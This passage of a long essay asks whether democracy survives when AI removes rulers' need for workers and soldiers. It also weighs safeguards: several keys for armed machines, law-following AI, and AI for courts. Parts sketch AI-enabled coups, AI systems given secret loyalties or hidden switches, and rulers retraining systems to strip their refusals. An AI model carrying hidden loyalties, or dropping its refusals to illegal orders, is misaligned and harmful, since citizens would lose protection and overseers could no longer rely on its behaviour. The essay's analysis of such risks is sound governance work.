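| Rival states | Rivalry: rulers fear defeat, or losing people and money | Give one state a lasting lead, or make people not worth competing for | Treaties with inspections |
| The ruler's conscience | Values: upbringing, beliefs and advisers | Flatter the ruler and replace advisers who object | Nothing reliable |

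Elections, courts and legislatures may not be safe from automation even if the constitution stays the same, because somebody has to carry out the rules. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and banned all political activity, including parliament's. Soldiers went to the National Assembly, where staff blocked the doors with furniture, crowds gathered outside, and some members climbed the fence to get in. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had voted to end martial law, and the soldiers left. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have members dragged out of the chamber, which Yoon denied.

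The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. Its ruling credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively. The Assembly needed 151 members in the building to hold a valid vote. Under the same constitution, machines that sealed every entrance within minutes might have kept it from reaching that number.

Elections could also lose their force without anyone canceling them. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, imagined a future United States in which the parties use biased AI systems run by big technology companies to choose candidates. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the most generous payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in. Voters would still have some influence, since politicians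 compete to pay them, but over little except the size of the payments.

A ruler's values can matter a lot, but they are hard to rely on. Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, gave up absolute power and arranged for elections in 2008, although many of his subjects wanted him to keep it. Earlier in his reign, in the early 1990s, Bhutan drove out around 100,000 people of Nepali origin. A king can also die or change his mind. AI might make a ruler's values more important, because a ruler with obedient machines could act on them, good or bad, with fewer people able to interfere.

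### Do institutions outlast the needs behind them?

If governments granted rights because they needed people, they might keep honoring those rights out of habit after the need has gone. What happened after conscription ended offers some encouragement. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960, the United States in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011, and all four have held competitive elections ever since. Hungary ended conscription in 2004, and by 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, no longer counted it as a democracy. But Turkey kept conscription and its democracy declined too, so the draft probably had little to do with the decline in either country.

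Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. In 2024 Britain's new government took a winter heating payment of up to £300 away from most pensioners. They could not strike because they had no jobs, but the governing party did badly in local elections the next spring, and the government restored the payment to about three quarters of pensioners.

Rich democracies have rarely fallen, as Boix's figures suggested. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, the year before its army took power, though 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 had fallen. Exceptions since then include Thailand, where the army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, and Turkey and Hungary, which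 were both well above Argentina's 1975 income when their democracies declined.

Even the original record is weaker evidence about the distant future than it seems. With no collapses in 736 years, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.4% a year. At that rate, a rich democracy would have about a one in three chance of collapsing within a century.

Recent trends are worse. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and V-Dem counted 45 in 2024. He also cites a study by Boese and colleagues, which recorded 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s. Only about one in five democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown. National wealth made a decline less likely to start but did not help stop one already under way.

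Democracy can weaken in a rich country as well. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach used 51 indicators to score how democratic each American state was from 2000 to 2018. He found that Republican control of a state's government explained declines, while party competition, polarization and demographic change mattered little. State governments needed their residents' work and taxes about as much in 2018 as in 2000, so politicians can weaken elections for partisan reasons even when they still depend on the public.

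In all these cases, the officials, the soldiers and most of the taxpayers were still people. Countries without conscription still needed volunteers for their armies, and they could bring the draft back, as Sweden decided to do in 2017, seven years after ending it. British pensioners relied on officials to count their votes, and many working people shared their anger. These examples show that a right can survive when a government stops needing people for one purpose but still needs them for others. No country has tested whether rights would survive if its government stopped needing people for nearly all purposes at once. The closest case is probably the American South, where Black men lost the vote, but even there they were still essential as workers.

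There is reason to expect some checks on rulers to survive, because they don't depend directly on the economy's need for workers. A party that loses an election usually accepts the result because it would rather wait for a chance to win the next one than fight. An officer tempted to join a coup expects other officers to defend the constitution, because they always have.

But Przeworski also gave a reason to doubt that elections would continue to include everybody. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he suggested that a vote can show both sides who would probably win a fight. If 60% of people support one party, and everyone is about equally strong and equally armed, the other 40% can see that rebellion would probably fail. Przeworski noted that votes stop showing this once war becomes technical and professional, although they still show what people want and how strongly they feel.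 With an army of machines, votes would not show at all who would win. A minority that controlled the machines could lose an election by 20 points and know that it would win the fight.

Elites might still hold elections to settle their own disputes peacefully, as British landowners did in the eighteenth century, but they would not need to let everyone vote.

### Von Knebel's ranking of the threats

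Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* is the broadest attempt so far to work out which supports of democracy AI would weaken. He reviewed research in political science, economics, international relations and security studies, and grouped its explanations of why democracies arise and why they last. He then considered how large-scale automation would affect each.

Von Knebel argues that democracies arose because economic development reduced inequality and because rulers needed large armies and came to need educated workers. Democracies then lasted because they outperformed dictatorships. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars and handled information better than centralized governments such as the Soviet Union's. Of these advantages, he thinks AI is most likely to remove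 the last, because it could process the masses of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's warning about dictators who feed AI with reports from frightened people is a good reason to doubt this.

He concludes that the automation of labor and rising inequality are the main threats to democracy, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. In his economic scenario, the threats reinforce each other. As inequality grows, redistribution would cost the rich more, so they try harder to block it, which increases inequality further. They also need other people less and less, until they only lose from democracy.

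The ranking is von Knebel's judgment of the literature. He didn't measure how much each factor mattered, and he acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data. He also largely left out a country's earlier experience of political competition and whether its neighbors are democracies, because he considered them less central and harder to change. Leaving them out makes democracy look more fragile, since they are among the factors most likely to sustain it after its economic supports have weakened.

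Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear. English farm laborers frightened the government in 1830 mostly by setting fires, and Aidt and Jensen found that uprisings abroad sped up reform. If fear of revolt mattered more than he thinks, automated police should be higher in his ranking. Ansell and Samuels also argue that some kinds of inequality help create democracies, which is hard to reconcile with the danger he sees in inequality.

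### Competition between states

Rival states have sometimes checked a ruler when the ruler's own subjects could not. Hadshar noted that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. Competition can also restrain rulers in peacetime. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* models rulers who provide public services because people and money might otherwise leave. In the model, citizens who already get good services have less reason to fight for democracy, and rulers have less reason to resist it. In data on countries since the Second World War, the level of democracy changed less often where neighboring countries were financially open, as the model predicts.

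Financial openness measures how easily money can move, and AI would widen the gap between how easily money moves and how easily people do. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its workers were leaving. A government that didn't need workers might be glad to see people go, and other governments would have less reason to let them in. Rulers would still compete for investors and engineers, but they might offer cheap electricity and low taxes instead of good schools.

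Competition between states could even work against ordinary people. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that under anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, competition strongly influences how well states treat people. Kulveit and colleagues quote the paper's claim that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A useful invention can therefore leave people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones.

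Suppose two rival states have equally large economies, and neither needs many human workers. One spends heavily on its people and grows by 2% a year. The other neglects its people, invests the money in chips and robots, and grows by 5%. After 20 years the second economy is almost 80% larger. If the economies had still depended on human workers, neglecting their health and schooling would have slowed the second state's growth, and it might have fallen behind.

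However, a state can survive with a smaller economy than its rivals. Competition can select the most effective states only if the others disappear or copy them. Conquest of whole countries has been rare since 1945, and nuclear weapons protect some governments that would otherwise be easy to defeat. North Korea has survived for decades beside a far richer and freer rival. The generous state in the example might be safe with an economy half the size of its neighbor's if it could deter an attack.

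It is also unclear whether despotic states are the most effective. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, argue that the most capable states are those in continuing competition with civil society, the organized part of the population outside the state. Strong unions, churches and newspapers force a government to keep improving, and a government that dominates them escapes that pressure. This is a good objection to the idea that competition always favors despots, but it assumes that society has the means to compete with the state. If people lost their economic importance, society might be too weak to push the state to improve.

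States can also change the conditions they compete under. Owen (2016) compares this to animals that alter their surroundings in ways that help them survive. The European Union, for example, admits only democracies, which has given governments that want to join a reason to hold fair elections. Democracies that dominated the supply of advanced chips could offer better access to countries that protected their citizens' rights. They would have to give up some sales and agree on which countries qualified.

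Rivalry would probably also make governments adopt AI sooner. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states. Leaders who feared attack or coercion were less willing to delay. So a world of many rivals might automate its armies and offices quickly, while a single dominant state could wait. But people living under that state would have no rival government to rescue them or offer a better example, and Hadshar worries that its rule could last indefinitely. She also thinks several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world's resources, if a binding agreement proves technically possible, and then coexist without competing.

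### Checks that don't depend on mass participation

Several proposals are meant to restrain rulers even if they no longer need many people. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that merely limit AI, such as required human oversight, to be stopgaps. The more money or power companies and governments lose because of a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the countries where people have the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

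New safeguards can also move power to whoever enforces them. Hadshar gives the example of inspectors who check AI systems for secret loyalties. They would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also remove any hidden switch that a well-meaning company had built to stop a government from abusing its systems. Weakening the government is not safe either. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AI could produce a state that controls everyone through surveillance, or one that loses too much legitimacy to do its job. The second would leave people with no public authority to protect them from powerful companies.

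Such safeguards would be easier to introduce while governments still need people. Stasavage found that assemblies could coexist with a strong bureaucracy if the assemblies came first, and the same may be true of courts and legislatures facing an automated state.

#### Several keys for the use of force

A country could build its armed machines to carry out a major order only when several officials approve it with their own digital keys. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 90% chance of approving a necessary order and a 30% chance of approving an abusive one.

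| Approvals required | Chance that a necessary order passes | Chance that an abusive order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Requiring three or four approvals blocks most abuses and few necessary orders, but the benefit depends on who the approvers are. If the president appoints two of the approvers and they always agree, an abusive order that needs three approvals passes 66% of the time instead of 16%. The power to approve would be safer with people who owe their positions to different groups, such as a senior judge and the leader of the opposition.

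Launching American nuclear missiles requires two officers to act together. That rule guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president, because the officers check only that an order is genuine, and the president alone can give it. For such a rule to check a ruler, the people who must act together would need the right to refuse an order because it was wrong.

The keyholders would enforce the arrangement by withholding their keys, which would work only as long as the machines couldn't run without those keys. A ruler could order a second set of machines without the locks, or find an engineer to remove them. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories and software, and the legislature would have to refuse money for any force the inspectors had not approved. A ruler with a private source of income could ignore the legislature, so this check depends on the legislature controlling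 where the government's money comes from.

#### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another approach is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* by O'Keefe and colleagues, summarized in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), proposes that they should refuse even when an illegal action would serve the people they work for. Human agents already have this duty. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still responsible for it. A law-following police robot would likewise refuse to arrest a judge for ruling against the president.

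Courts often take months to decide what the law is. South Korea's Constitutional Court had almost four months to consider Yoon's martial law, but a machine outside the Assembly would have had minutes. It might do better with a narrow rule never to keep legislators out of their chamber, whoever gives the order. The rule would occasionally be wrong, such as during a fire, but ordinary emergency exceptions could cover most of those cases.

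Existing law also has gaps because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when humans do them but could be damaging at AI's speed and scale. For instance, an officer may legally watch a street, but a government that watches every street all the time can find out who attends which meetings. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to define for a machine.

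A ruler could also change the law before giving the order. In March 1933 the German parliament, with Communist members shut out and stormtroopers in the building, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. Machines that followed the law as written would have enforced his decrees. To refuse, they would have needed to recognize that the act had been passed illegitimately, and few people would want software to judge the legitimacy of every law.

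The developer would build the duty into the system, outside testers would check it, and courts would say what the law required. Once the system was in use, its refusal would be the main obstacle to an illegal order, but anyone able to retrain it could remove that obstacle. A developer could withhold new versions from a government that tried to do this. However, the Pentagon's move to other suppliers after its break with Anthropic suggests that withholding wouldn't work for long unless all developers had the same duty. The public also can't count on governments to wait for safe systems. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted early on that society would reject autonomous agents without credible ways to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds that this has not happened.

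#### AI for courts and legislatures

Courts and legislatures might keep their rules but fall far behind an executive branch that could use AI to draft a thousand regulations in an afternoon. Hadshar therefore favors giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislative committee could use them to find powers hidden in a long bill, and a court could use them to check whether an agency had treated similar cases alike.

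Equally capable models wouldn't make the branches of government equal if one branch had far more computing power. If an agency runs a million copies of a model and the court that supervises it runs a hundred, the court can examine only a small sample of the agency's decisions. A sample could catch routine abuses, but not a single well-hidden one. The branches would also need different suppliers, or at least their own hardware. Otherwise the executive could press a shared supplier to slant the court's system, or the supplier could slant every branch's system itself.

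The legislature could enforce its access by refusing to pass a budget until the executive complied, as long as the executive needed the money. Courts have less to withhold, though they can refuse to approve warrants or convict defendants. These refusals matter only if the police still respect them. Good advice would help judges notice an abuse, but they would still need people or machines to carry out their rulings.

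Kulveit and colleagues suggest that individuals could have AI delegates too, which would follow complicated negotiations and argue for their interests. These delegates could help large numbers of people organize quickly, which has always been hard. But they can't give people anything to bargain with, so someone whose work and taxes no longer matter would still have little to offer in a negotiation.

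#### Shares in AI companies

Wide ownership of AI companies could give people more bargaining power than state payments would, because shares usually carry votes as well as income. If citizens owned 30% of an AI company and could vote those shares themselves, they might help remove directors who let a ruler who was breaking the law use its systems. The company could then withhold its services from that ruler.

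Who casts a national fund's shareholder votes matters more than who receives its dividends. If the government appoints the fund's manager, those votes add to the government's power. Norway's fund, for example, votes at thousands of companies' meetings, but individual Norwegians don't cast those votes. If citizens elected the manager separately, the manager would be more independent of the government. But founders often keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta with only about an eighth of its shares, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote him.

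Courts and share registries would enforce people's ownership, and they could refuse to recognize any transfer a ruler tried to force. Owners in other countries would have some extra protection, since their governments could retaliate against a seizure by freezing the ruler's assets abroad.
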